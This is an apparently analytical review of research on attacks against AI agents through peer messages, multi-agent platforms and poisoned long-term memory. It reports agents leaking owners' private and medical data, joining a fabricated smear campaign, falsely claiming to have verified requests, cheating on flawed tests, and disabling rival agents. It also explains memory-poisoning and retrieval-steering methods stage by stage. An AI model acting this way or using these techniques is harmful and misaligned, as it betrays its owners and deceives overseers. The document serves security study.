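How strongly a command registered with the model as user text predicted whether the agent obeyed it. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a secret file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group of attempts where the command registered least as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most. A plain statement that the text came from the user was often enough to make the command register more strongly as user text.

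Imitating the model's own reasoning also worked. In a similar task, ordinary injections almost always failed on five of the six models tested. Adding forged reasoning raised success to between 56% and 70%. In a separate chat test, Ye and colleagues kept the forged argument but removed the model's characteristic style, and success fell from 61% to 10%.

Agents that run on the same model tend to write alike. A peer's message might therefore resemble the receiver's own reasoning more than a human's message would, and the receiver might defer to it more for that reason. This is conjecture, because Ye and colleagues did not test messages between agents, but it would explain extra obedience to peers without assuming that agents generally believe their peers are honest.

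### A job to do and a tool to do it with

Lupinacci and colleagues favour an additional explanation, which they summarise as "capability implies permission". On this view, an agent runs a harmful command because it has a tool that can run it. In 11 of the 80 successful direct attacks, the model identified the command as malicious and still ran it.

A further test on three of the models replaced the command line with narrower tools. The first was meant only to check whether another computer was reachable. Direct and document attacks still worked on all three models, because the malicious prompt got the agent to insert a second command into the tool's input. The peer attack failed on all three because the invoked agent kept only the network address, which was all the tool needed.

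This result fits poorly with the theory that models simply obey their peers, because the peer route was now the only safe one. Lupinacci and colleagues point out that nothing in this set-up manipulated the invoked agent. The agent received a request and did the part that its tool was for.

They also describe a tool built on a file-search program with an option to run commands on the files it finds. With this tool, the peer attack worked on all three models. The agents did not misuse the first tool at a peer's request, but they did use a dangerous feature that the second tool openly offered. This fits the idea that agents treat a tool's abilities as permission, although the evidence covers only three models and two tools.

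None of these experiments varied the worker's role by itself. A simple test would be to give the same model the same command and tool, once with instructions to carry out other agents' requests and once with instructions to help a user. Without this comparison, the worker's role remains a plausible explanation with little direct evidence for or against it.

### Do models trust other agents more than people?

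Experiments that change only the stated source of a piece of advice mostly suggest that language models don't give it extra weight because it comes from another model. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with answers that supposedly came from friends, human experts or other language models. The answers attributed to each source were right half the time. When nine sources all gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, the models followed experts 36.5% of the time and other language models 16.0% of the time. Experts also had more influence than language models on questions that needed several steps of reasoning (39.0% against 15.5%) and on moral judgements (63.9% against 38.7%). Friends had about as much influence as language models.

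A second experiment set one human's answer against one language model's. The models being tested rarely changed their answers, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert between 81% and 95% of the time, depending on the type of question. When the human was described as a friend, they more often moved towards the language model. Whether the models favoured the human or the machine therefore depended mostly on the human's supposed expertise.

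Other work gives mixed results on whether models trust humans more than machines. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which language models acting as judges trusted identical content more when its label named a human author. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) asked models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for 27 tasks, and found their biases inconsistent. None of this transfers easily to harmful commands, because believing an answer is different from running a program, and neither a friend nor an expert has the authority of the agent's own user.

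The closest test of actions on recent models is TrustFork, from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026). An orchestrator, in some runs GPT-5.6-Sol or Kimi-K3, divides a job among four workers, one of which has a harmful private goal. The orchestrator sees a label for each worker, such as whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family, and the label can be false. Reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the harmful worker's answer from 25.9% to 74.6%, but the share in which that answer determined the action rose only from 18.1% to 25.3%.

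Mao and colleagues attribute such shifts to the label alone, but in the examples they print, the set of workers changes along with the label and may explain part of the difference. The benchmark also compares one agent's label with another's, so it cannot show whether orchestrators favour agents over people.

TrustFork shows how hard it can be for an agent to withdraw trust it has given. Even when another worker's evidence contradicted the harmful answer, orchestrators acted on that answer in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and software. For GPT-5.6-Sol the figure was 48.6% in one software environment and 55.4% in another. When Mao and colleagues told a MiniMax-M3 orchestrator that the workers' model labels were verified, its harm score rose in all three environments, from 17.6 to 24.1 in the worst case. Verification confirms which model a worker runs on, but that worker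 may still have read a poisoned document.

An agent may also come to trust a source that has given it useful help. In *The Long Con on the Web* (2026), Xu, Dong and colleagues had websites give coding agents five rounds of correct help before asking for something harmful. On average, the agents complied in 71.4% of 56 simulated workplaces, with up to two attempts in each. Codex running GPT-5.5 complied in 85.7%. The researchers report that the earlier help made the agents more likely to comply. Agents might respond the same way to another agent that had helped them, but the help in this study came from websites.

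No published experiment appears to have sent a model the same harmful command twice, labelled once as coming from its user and once from a peer agent. Nor does anyone appear to have repeated the two 2025 experiments on current models, which are several generations newer. Trust in peers, in the sense that Lupinacci and colleagues intend, would be the difference between two probabilities:

trust in peers = P(runs the command if the label names a peer) − P(runs the same command if the label names the user)

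The receiver's instructions, its tools and every other word of the message would have to stay the same. Researchers could then change the role, the tools and the wording one at a time to see how much each contributes. Adding a human stranger as a third label would answer the question about Ash and Flux.

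## What goes wrong only when many agents interact?

Measuring how one agent treats one peer, by changing only the label on a message, would not predict what a hundred agents do together, because agents on a shared platform also respond to each other's responses. An agent that posts a false claim can see it come back with dozens of others apparently agreeing. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) gives the fullest account of such effects, describing test attacks on a live platform inside the company.

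More than 100 agents used the platform, each acting for a human owner. Unlike OpenClaw, the platform was meant for interaction between agents with different owners. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several versions of GPT-5, kept persistent context, and woke every few minutes without anyone prompting them. They could post on a public forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, pay one another and trade in a marketplace. They also voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low reputation score lost access to some tools. By the time of the attacks, they had weeks of conversation history.

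### A game that went round in circles

In the first test, the attacker sent one agent a message presented as a relay game. The instructions were to look up its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and pass on the same instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used over 100 model calls, which the victims' owners paid for. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a later post by some of the same researchers, gives the spread as more than 100 agents. Six is more likely to be right, since the larger figure may be a count of calls, not agents.

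Microsoft Research argues that none of its attacks can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation. This seems doubtful for the relay game, because someone could send each agent the message separately and see whether it complies. If each agent complies with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(message gets through n agents) = p^n

A chain of six has even odds of completing when p is about 0.89. The result suggests that these agents complied almost every time, unless the researchers made several attempts and described the best one. They do not give the number of attempts. The network added the loop, which turned one message into a long and expensive disruption. Some other self-copying attacks save themselves in agents' files, but Microsoft Research does not report that this message did.

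### When agreement is mistaken for evidence

The second attack was a smear campaign. The attacker got one agent to post on the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote the post and add comments. Eventually 42 agents wrote 299 comments, 108 of which came from the agent that had posted the claim. Some agents invented supporting details, for example that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

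Votes made the post more visible, which brought in more comments, and the comments then looked like evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this signal-based propagation, in which many agents act on a public signal such as a reputation score, and each action becomes part of the signal that the next agent reads. A test of one agent could easily miss it, since each agent may need only a slight tendency to go along with the others. It is hard to tell how much of the pile-on was spontaneous, because Microsoft Research does not say how many of the 42 agents the attacker had nudged or how many comments an ordinary post attracted.

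The third attack exploited the victims' caution. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, a technique known in computer security as a Sybil attack. Each agent contacted the victims about the same invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it, so a victim that checked with them was still getting its answer from the attacker.

Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had corresponded with, a summary of each conversation, timestamps and message counts. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its system prompt, changing its standing instructions. Microsoft Research does not report whether this affected the agent's later behavior. A third said it had already verified the request, but the system logs did not support this.

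The victims mistakenly treated the three messages as independent. Suppose a message from an auditor is ten times as likely if the audit is real as if it is invented. Three independent messages would then favour a real audit by a factor of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. But if one person controls all three accounts, the second and third messages are almost certain to follow the first whether or not the audit is real, so the factor stays at about 10. Some agents saw the problem and refused, and one of them wrote that several voices agreeing did not prove their authority.

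Agents can also give agreement too much weight even when none of them is lying. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, while the decisive facts were scattered among individual agents. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly.

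Making agents more sceptical of one another would therefore make them harder for false auditors to fool, but also more likely to ignore the one agent that has important information. Anthropic points out that people rely on institutions such as courts and peer review to handle this trade-off, and that agents have no equivalent yet.

### A stranger's request in a colleague's words

In the last attack, an owner had entrusted an agent with details of a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. The attacker never contacted this agent, but told a second agent that it was the first one's "onboarding buddy" and should ask the first agent about its set-up and report back.

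The go-between introduced itself warmly, said it wanted to be useful, and expanded the attacker's brief instruction into a list of questions. Over five messages, and without either owner's knowledge, the victim disclosed all four kinds of information to the go-between, which passed them to the attacker.

As in Triedman and colleagues' experiments, the relayed request no longer showed where it came from, but here the go-between also made it more persuasive. Detecting the attack would have required a record of the messages the go-between received and sent. The researchers saw similar relaying elsewhere on the platform, where some agents summarised other agents' private messages for the attacker and some forwarded fake security alerts to their human owners.

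### Caution spread too

A few agents became more guarded without specific instructions. One, whose system prompt contained only a general line about protecting its owner's data, began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post on the forum. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

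This went further than Doug's warning to Mira in the February study because it reached agents outside the original discussion. Microsoft Research credits the manifesto with improving resistance across the network, but did not compare agents that had read it with agents that hadn't. Some agents echoed the manifesto's language, which is good evidence that they had read it but weaker evidence that they would have complied without it. The false accusation had also appeared on the forum, so the forum's voting system did not reliably favour good advice.

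Microsoft Research reports that "many" agents in the platform test believed the false auditors and "a subset" resisted, but gives no rates for either. The test had no control groups, and Microsoft Research doesn't say which models fell for which attack. No full paper on the test appears to have been published by early December 2026. The team's follow-up work is better controlled but involves only two parties at a time, so it doesn't show what happens in large groups of agents. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), for example, found that agents negotiating for a user almost always closed the deal, often at the worst possible price.

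### How one agent's cheating spreads

The evidence is stronger on what happens without an attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid fixed each experiment's design, predictions and analyses before it began.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade treating test inputs specially and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a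 record of their teammates' submitted code. In most cases, a label showed whether the system had accepted the code.

In live teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These groups may have differed in other ways, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates too. A later experiment avoided this difficulty by planting a set number of accepted cheats in the record:

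| Model | No cheats in the record | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna that cheated when they worked alone in an earlier experiment. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone but read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence. Much of the initial cheating therefore came from how the instructions described success, before any agent had influenced another.

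Even the spread of cheating may depend less on trust in peers than the word "contagion" suggests. When Vaid presented a cheat that the system had accepted as a teammate's work, all 84 agents copied it. When he presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 copied it. Crediting a teammate increased copying somewhat, but for most agents a working solution that the system had accepted was enough. Agents were also much more likely to copy a cheat written by an agent than one written by the experimenters (48 of 84 against 11 of 84). This fits the idea that models defer to text resembling their own, though the two sets of cheats may have differed in other ways.

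Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been caught. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

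Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. That gap probably overstates the influence of a single neighbour, because an agent that starts cheating can lead its neighbours to cheat and then count as having cheating neighbours. Cheating hardly ever began without some prompt, as only 2 of 314 agents cheated in separate teams of 7 and 256 with an empty record.

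The cheating was far from universal in its spread. No agent cheated on the networks' second problem, which supplied a third of the network data. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The total of 20,111 agents counts agents once per round in some experiments. Counting each agent only once in the two largest of those experiments lowers the total to about 12,400.

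Another study found nearly the opposite ranking of models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models in a setting that rewarded cheating, then gave the code those models wrote to other agents as examples. One cheat was a configuration file that made failed tests appear to pass. After ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used a cheat in 84.9% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, whereas GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, did so in 17.4%.

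A model's resistance to one cheat thus doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread well because it looked like part of a normal test setup. A cruder cheat, which ended the program early and signaled success, spread much less. But on hard problems, this cruder cheat became more common as Gemini 3.1 Pro agents copied from one another, even after the original cheating agent had left the chain. The justifications in the code also became more persuasive. On the full set of problems, correct solutions generally diluted the cheating.

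The most relevant result for memory comes from a test in which Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated again within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The habit mostly did not carry over through notes, at least not through the ones these agents chose to write.

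### Agents in each other's way

Agents can harm one another simply because their owners want different things. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model legitimate orders to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised hostile code as another agent's work.

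The outcome depended heavily on the model. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of the Claude Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then relented. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In successful truces, the agents often apologised in shared files, removed their hostile code and asked a human to decide.

Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices, and a choice that is harmless when one agent makes it can be ruinous when many do. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A test of a single agent would have shown only a program that sent requests very frequently. Agents selling the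 same product also began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel, and without one they matched each other's prices through the public listings.

### One user's habit becomes another user's error

Shared memory can cause similar trouble in a single agent that several people use. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied agents that store one user's reasonable request and later apply it to somebody else. For example, a user asks a hospital database how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

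Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of contamination. Semantic contamination changes what a phrase such as "last year" means. Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes the data, for instance by rounding costs that the next user needs in full. In procedural contamination, the agent adopts someone else's way of working. In a simulated Slack workspace, one user approved of leaving out messages with links when counting activity, and the agent later left them out of another user's ranking.

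The researchers wrote 34 such conventions and paired each with up to three later tasks, running each pair three times on GPT-4o. The agent had completed all of these tasks correctly without the stored convention. Adding the convention changed the outcome in 57% of runs in the Slack workspace, and in 60% and 71% on two hospital databases. The researchers chose conventions that would conflict with the later tasks, so these rates do not estimate how often contamination happens in an ordinary office. GPT-4o is also several generations old. But the errors were hard to notice. On one of the hospital databases, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers.

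Yang and colleagues then had a language model remove personal conventions before anything entered the shared memory. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, where the memory consisted of conversation. It fell only from 60% to 41% on the harder hospital database, where the agent also stored the code from earlier answers. The cleaning removed the sentence about rounding but left the rounding in the code, and the agent then copied that code.

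Labelling memories by user does not fully solve the problem either. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents whose shared memory named the user behind each preference. The agents were told to treat other people's preferences only as weak hints, but some still applied them, including one user's taste for a hot drink and another's for business-class flights. It is easier to stop an agent from seeing another user's entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which separate stores for each user, or a check on who owned an entry, blocked the retrieval of other people's data. But users can then no longer benefit from what the agent learned while helping their colleagues, which is usually why they share a memory.

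## How does a planted memory come to steer a later action?

The hospital agents that misread "last year" went wrong because of notes that nobody had planted. An attacker who wants a similar result has to get hostile content through three stages. The agent must store the content (write), the software must bring it back into the context window in a later session (retrieve), and the model must let it change what the agent does (use). The attack fails if any one of these fails, so

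P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve, given write) × P(use, given retrieve)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 95% chance of storing an attacker's note, the agent retrieves the note in 60% of later sessions on the same subject, and the model acts on a retrieved note 70% of the time. The attack's chance of success in any one later session on that subject is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70, or about 40%.

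The write happens only once, but every later session on the subject gives the note another chance. If those sessions are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in ten is

0.95 × [1 − (1 − 0.60 × 0.70)^10] = 0.95 × (1 − 0.58^10) ≈ 0.95

By then, almost the only way for the attack to fail is for the agent never to have stored the note.

Real sessions probably aren't independent, because each one involves the same note, search software and model. If the note's wording doesn't match how the owner phrases requests, the search may miss it repeatedly. In the extreme case where all ten sessions turn out alike, the chance stays at 0.40.

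*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems by slipping one hostile instruction into the first task of a series and following the agent through the rest. With one system, Letta, the agent carried out the instruction in 15.3% of later tasks. If the outcomes of those tasks were independent, about seven in ten series of average length would contain at least one success, but only 16.7% did. The successes seem to have been concentrated in a few series where the instruction worked repeatedly. They were more spread out with another system, A-MEM, where the agent carried out the instruction in 21.0% of later tasks and at least once in 45.7% of series.

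One successful attack can also make the next more likely, because an agent that acts on a planted note may record what it did and so create a second hostile note. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues call this propagation, as distinct from the persistence of the original note, and found it in all five systems. But an owner who notices the first strange action may delete the note.

### Write

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

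- Explicit saves. The agent reads an instruction to remember something and stores what it specifies. The instruction should come from the owner, but the model may also follow one that it finds on a web page.
- Automatic saving. The system prompt contains a standing policy, such as saving anything relevant, and the model judges what qualifies.
- Summaries. Hostile text can survive when the model condenses a long or finished conversation.
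- Lessons from experience. After a task, the agent writes up what it did as a skill for next time, including any step it took from a hostile document.

The attacker controls the exact wording of a memory only when it is saved explicitly. In the other channels, the model selects and rephrases what it stores, so it may drop the hostile part. In untuned runs by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, Mem0, which uses a model to extract separate facts from each session, kept some version of the hostile instruction 61% of the time. The other four memory systems kept it about 98% of the time or more.

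Harmless material can also make an attack less likely to reach memory. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how many items an agent's tool returned alongside the poisoned one. Raising that number from one to ten cut the share of attacks that reached memory from 75–83% to 52–61%.

Checking a memory when an agent saves it can also miss hostile content that is added later behind a link. When Ash saved the link to the constitution in its memory, the rules there were harmless, and the hostile rules came later.

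### Retrieve

Agents load some stored material without searching for it. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which automatically load a main instruction file at the start of each session, so hostile text in that file always reaches the model. The file can also direct the agent to other files, such as notes on the owner's preferences, but these enter the context only if the model opens them.

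Larger stores rely on search by similarity. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares the embedding q of the current request with the embedding m of each stored note, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ × ‖m‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose Ben's request to pay a supplier has the embedding (3, 4) and the planted note about the supplier's bank account has (4, 3). Their similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. A note about Ben's holiday plans, at (4, −3), scores 0. The software then gives the model the K notes with the highest scores.

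The attacker doesn't need to know Ben's exact words, because a note about a supplier's bank details will resemble most requests to pay that supplier. But the note must match the request more closely than most other stored notes, since the software returns only the top matches. In Zang and colleagues' tests, which placed each planted note among 1,000 harmless ones, the whole attack succeeded in 34–39% of cases when the software returned only the top note and in 67–73% when it returned the top five.

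Retrieval can fail even when the hostile text is in the store. Graphiti, another of the systems in *MemoryDojo*, keeps the full text of a session but answers searches with short statements about how people and things are related. In one banking run, it stored the hostile instruction word for word, but none of the statements it returned included the instruction.

### Use

Once a note is in the context window, the model can't reliably tell whose words it is reading, as with a message from a peer agent. A memory may be more persuasive than the web page it came from, because it often carries no sign of its source and appears next to genuine preferences in notes the agent is instructed to rely on. The page itself might have looked suspicious, but the model no longer sees it.

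Models also imitate examples. Many agents retrieve records of earlier tasks so that the model will repeat what worked. A false record can therefore change an agent's behaviour even if it contains no instruction.

Gadgil and colleagues found that outside content rarely got Claude Code or Codex to overwrite their memory files, but that hostile text already in those files could steer the agents. They suggest that the agents treat the files as more privileged than outside content. That may be right, but the two findings involve different behaviors, and an agent might be reluctant to edit a file yet still be willing to follow it.

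Models also don't act on much of what they retrieve. In Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues' untuned attacks, the agent carried out the hostile instruction in less than a quarter of the tasks where it retrieved that instruction. With instructions tuned to each memory system, the highest rate was 64%, so the 70% in the hypothetical case would better fit a more carefully prepared attack.

### Why an attacker can't perfect each stage separately

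The same piece of text has to pass all three stages, and changes that help at one can hurt at another. Zang and colleagues tested four existing attacks on four memory systems. When phrases were added to make the content easier to find later, the share that agents stored fell from 59.4% to 47.3%, apparently because the additions weakened the hostile message. The memory systems also rewrote what they stored, which removed some of the added phrases. Searches found the original text 93.1% of the time, but the rewritten version 77.9%.

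Zang and colleagues' attack, PipePoison, runs the whole sequence on copies of the memory software, finds the stage that limits the attack, and rewrites the planted text to work better at that stage. It succeeded in 73.4% of cases on average across 12 combinations of agent and memory software running GPT-5.4, compared with 54.3% for the best earlier attack. Without an attack, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases.

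Published stage rates often can't be put straight into the formula. PipePoison's average rates were 76.1% for writing and 94.2% for retrieval. Their product is 71.7%, which is lower than the overall success rate of 73.4%. This is possible because Zang and colleagues count a retrieval whenever anything derived from the hostile page comes back, even if the hostile part has been lost. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the write stage alone.

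### How the attacks developed

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, took the write stage for granted. They assumed that the attacker could add records directly to the agent's store, for instance because it drew on a public source that anyone can edit. They also assumed that the victim's request would contain a trigger, a short phrase chosen by the attacker. Their method searched for a phrase that minimised

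−(average distance from ordinary requests) + λ × (average distance from the centre of requests containing the phrase)

where distances are between embeddings and λ sets the balance between the two goals. Requests with the phrase ended up close together and far from everything else. The planted records contained the same phrase, so those requests retrieved them, while ordinary requests retrieved ordinary records. Further conditions kept the phrase readable and made sure that the records led to the harmful action.

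Chen and colleagues planted between 2 and 20 records in the stores of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a hospital-records agent, running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models. On average, the agents retrieved only planted records in 81.2% of tests, and 62.6% of tests ended in the harmful outcome. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point. The models are now very old, and few attackers can both edit an agent's store and get an odd phrase into its owner's request.

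*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user account on an agent that keeps everyone's questions and answers in a shared memory. In one version, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a false claim that A's records are now filed under patient B. The agent looks up B and stores the question with its reasoning. The attacker then repeats this with shorter and shorter versions of the claim. Because the agent retrieves its earlier answers as examples, it keeps looking up B even after the claim is gone from the question. The memory now contains normal-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B. When another user asks about A, the agent follows those examples and may return B's prescription.

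On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the corrupted reasoning, as did 76.8% of the victims' later questions. The victims' rate ranged from 57.0% for patient numbers to 98.9% for a shopping agent on GPT-4o. The conditions favoured the attacker, who asked nearly a quarter of all the questions in the hospital and shopping tests, and the memories started empty or almost empty. In a follow-up on one hospital database, raising the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 cut the victims' rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. The same change had little effect on the other two datasets, so adding harmless questions isn't a reliable defence. Zang and colleagues adapted MINJA to work through outside content instead of a user account, and their version succeeded in 48.2% of cases on GPT-5.4.

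In the attack described in Srivastava and He's *MemoryGraft* (2025), the attacker hides false records of past success in a harmless-looking document, such as a software project's README file. An agent that reads the file stores the records as if they described its own experience. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves them by meaning or by shared words and copies the unsafe procedure. The owner's request needs no trigger, because the similarity between the tasks is enough to retrieve the records.

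The attack in *InjecMEM* (2026) uses a single interaction to plant a two-part text, with one part for each of the last two stages. The first part is meant to match later requests, and the second is a command tuned to keep working whatever else is in the context.

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked how a planted instruction could survive in two common types of memory. The first is a sliding window, which keeps recent material and discards the oldest. The attacker plants an instruction to revisit the attacker's page every round, so a fresh copy enters the window before the old one drops out. The second is a searchable store, from which the instruction may not be retrieved if later requests are about something else. To get around this, the attacker surrounds the instruction with sentences on many common subjects, so that some copy will match almost any request.

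Both methods worked on agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The instruction stayed in the sliding window for more than 20 rounds, while ordinary injections dropped out. In the searchable store, about 23 of the top 50 results were malicious, even for unrelated requests.

Yang, He and colleagues' main experiments don't establish their conclusion that a single exposure can compromise an agent permanently. Agents with a searchable store of 3,000 entries went through 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead them to the hostile page. The sliding-window method also depends on the attacker's page staying online. The success rate fell from about 77% when the agent stored its raw history to 15% or less when it stored reflections or condensed lessons. In Zang and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.4, agents stored this attack's message in 23.1% of cases and acted on it in 18.7%.

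### Two agents, one model

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to compare the ways into memory. They presented it in June 2026, along with a list of nine weaknesses. Two are the model's familiar difficulties in separating instructions from data and keeping track of sources. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and don't ask for summaries to leave out untrusted material. The other five are in the software:

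- Nothing checks an entry before it goes into memory.
- Trusted and untrusted text share one context window.
- An outsider can force a summary by supplying enough text.
- Nothing checks a new skill.
- An agent that refines its skills can build on a hostile step, because the step ran without an error.

The benchmark's 3,240 test cases span seven kinds of work, such as email, web browsing and running scripts, and cover six attacks. An explicit command in outside text instructs the agent to remember something. A conditional command takes effect only when the user gives a routine reply such as "yes". Repetition makes a claim look important enough to keep in a summary. A false fact looks like ordinary background knowledge, and a false success record describes a task that never took place. In the last attack, a hostile step becomes part of a new skill.

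Each test had two sessions. In the first, the agent did a task that exposed it to the hostile text, and a separate judge model checked whether the agent had stored the message. In the second, the user asked for something on a related subject, and the judge checked whether the agent's answer or action reflected the stored message. Dash and colleagues ran the tests on OpenClaw and on Hermes, a Nous Research agent that can write its own skills. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B.

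In the table, "acted on" is the share of stored messages that affected the second session, so it covers both retrieval and use. "Overall" is the product of the two published rates.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on | OpenClaw: overall | Hermes: stored | Hermes: acted on | Hermes: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
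| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repetition | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False success record | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Hostile skill | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

OpenClaw has no figures for hostile skills because it doesn't turn finished tasks into skills by itself. On the five attacks that both agents faced, Hermes stored twice as many hostile messages and acted on a much larger share of them. The two differences multiply, so the attacks succeeded about eight times as often against Hermes as against OpenClaw.

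Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in design. Hermes is more permissive about what it saves, and it condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, which an attacker can easily supply. It also puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw, by their account, retrieves memories only when the model chooses to search.

Both agents used the same model, so the model can't account for the difference, which makes this explanation more convincing. But the agents differ in several ways, and Dash and colleagues didn't test each difference separately. OpenClaw's current version also loads MEMORY.md automatically in private sessions with the owner, so its advantage may be smaller in those sessions.

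The comparison is more informative than the absolute rates. Other models may behave differently. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted, instead of having a tool fetch it. The later request was also always on a related subject, which made the agent more likely to retrieve the planted memory than it would be in a random session.

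### Why freer memory is easier to poison

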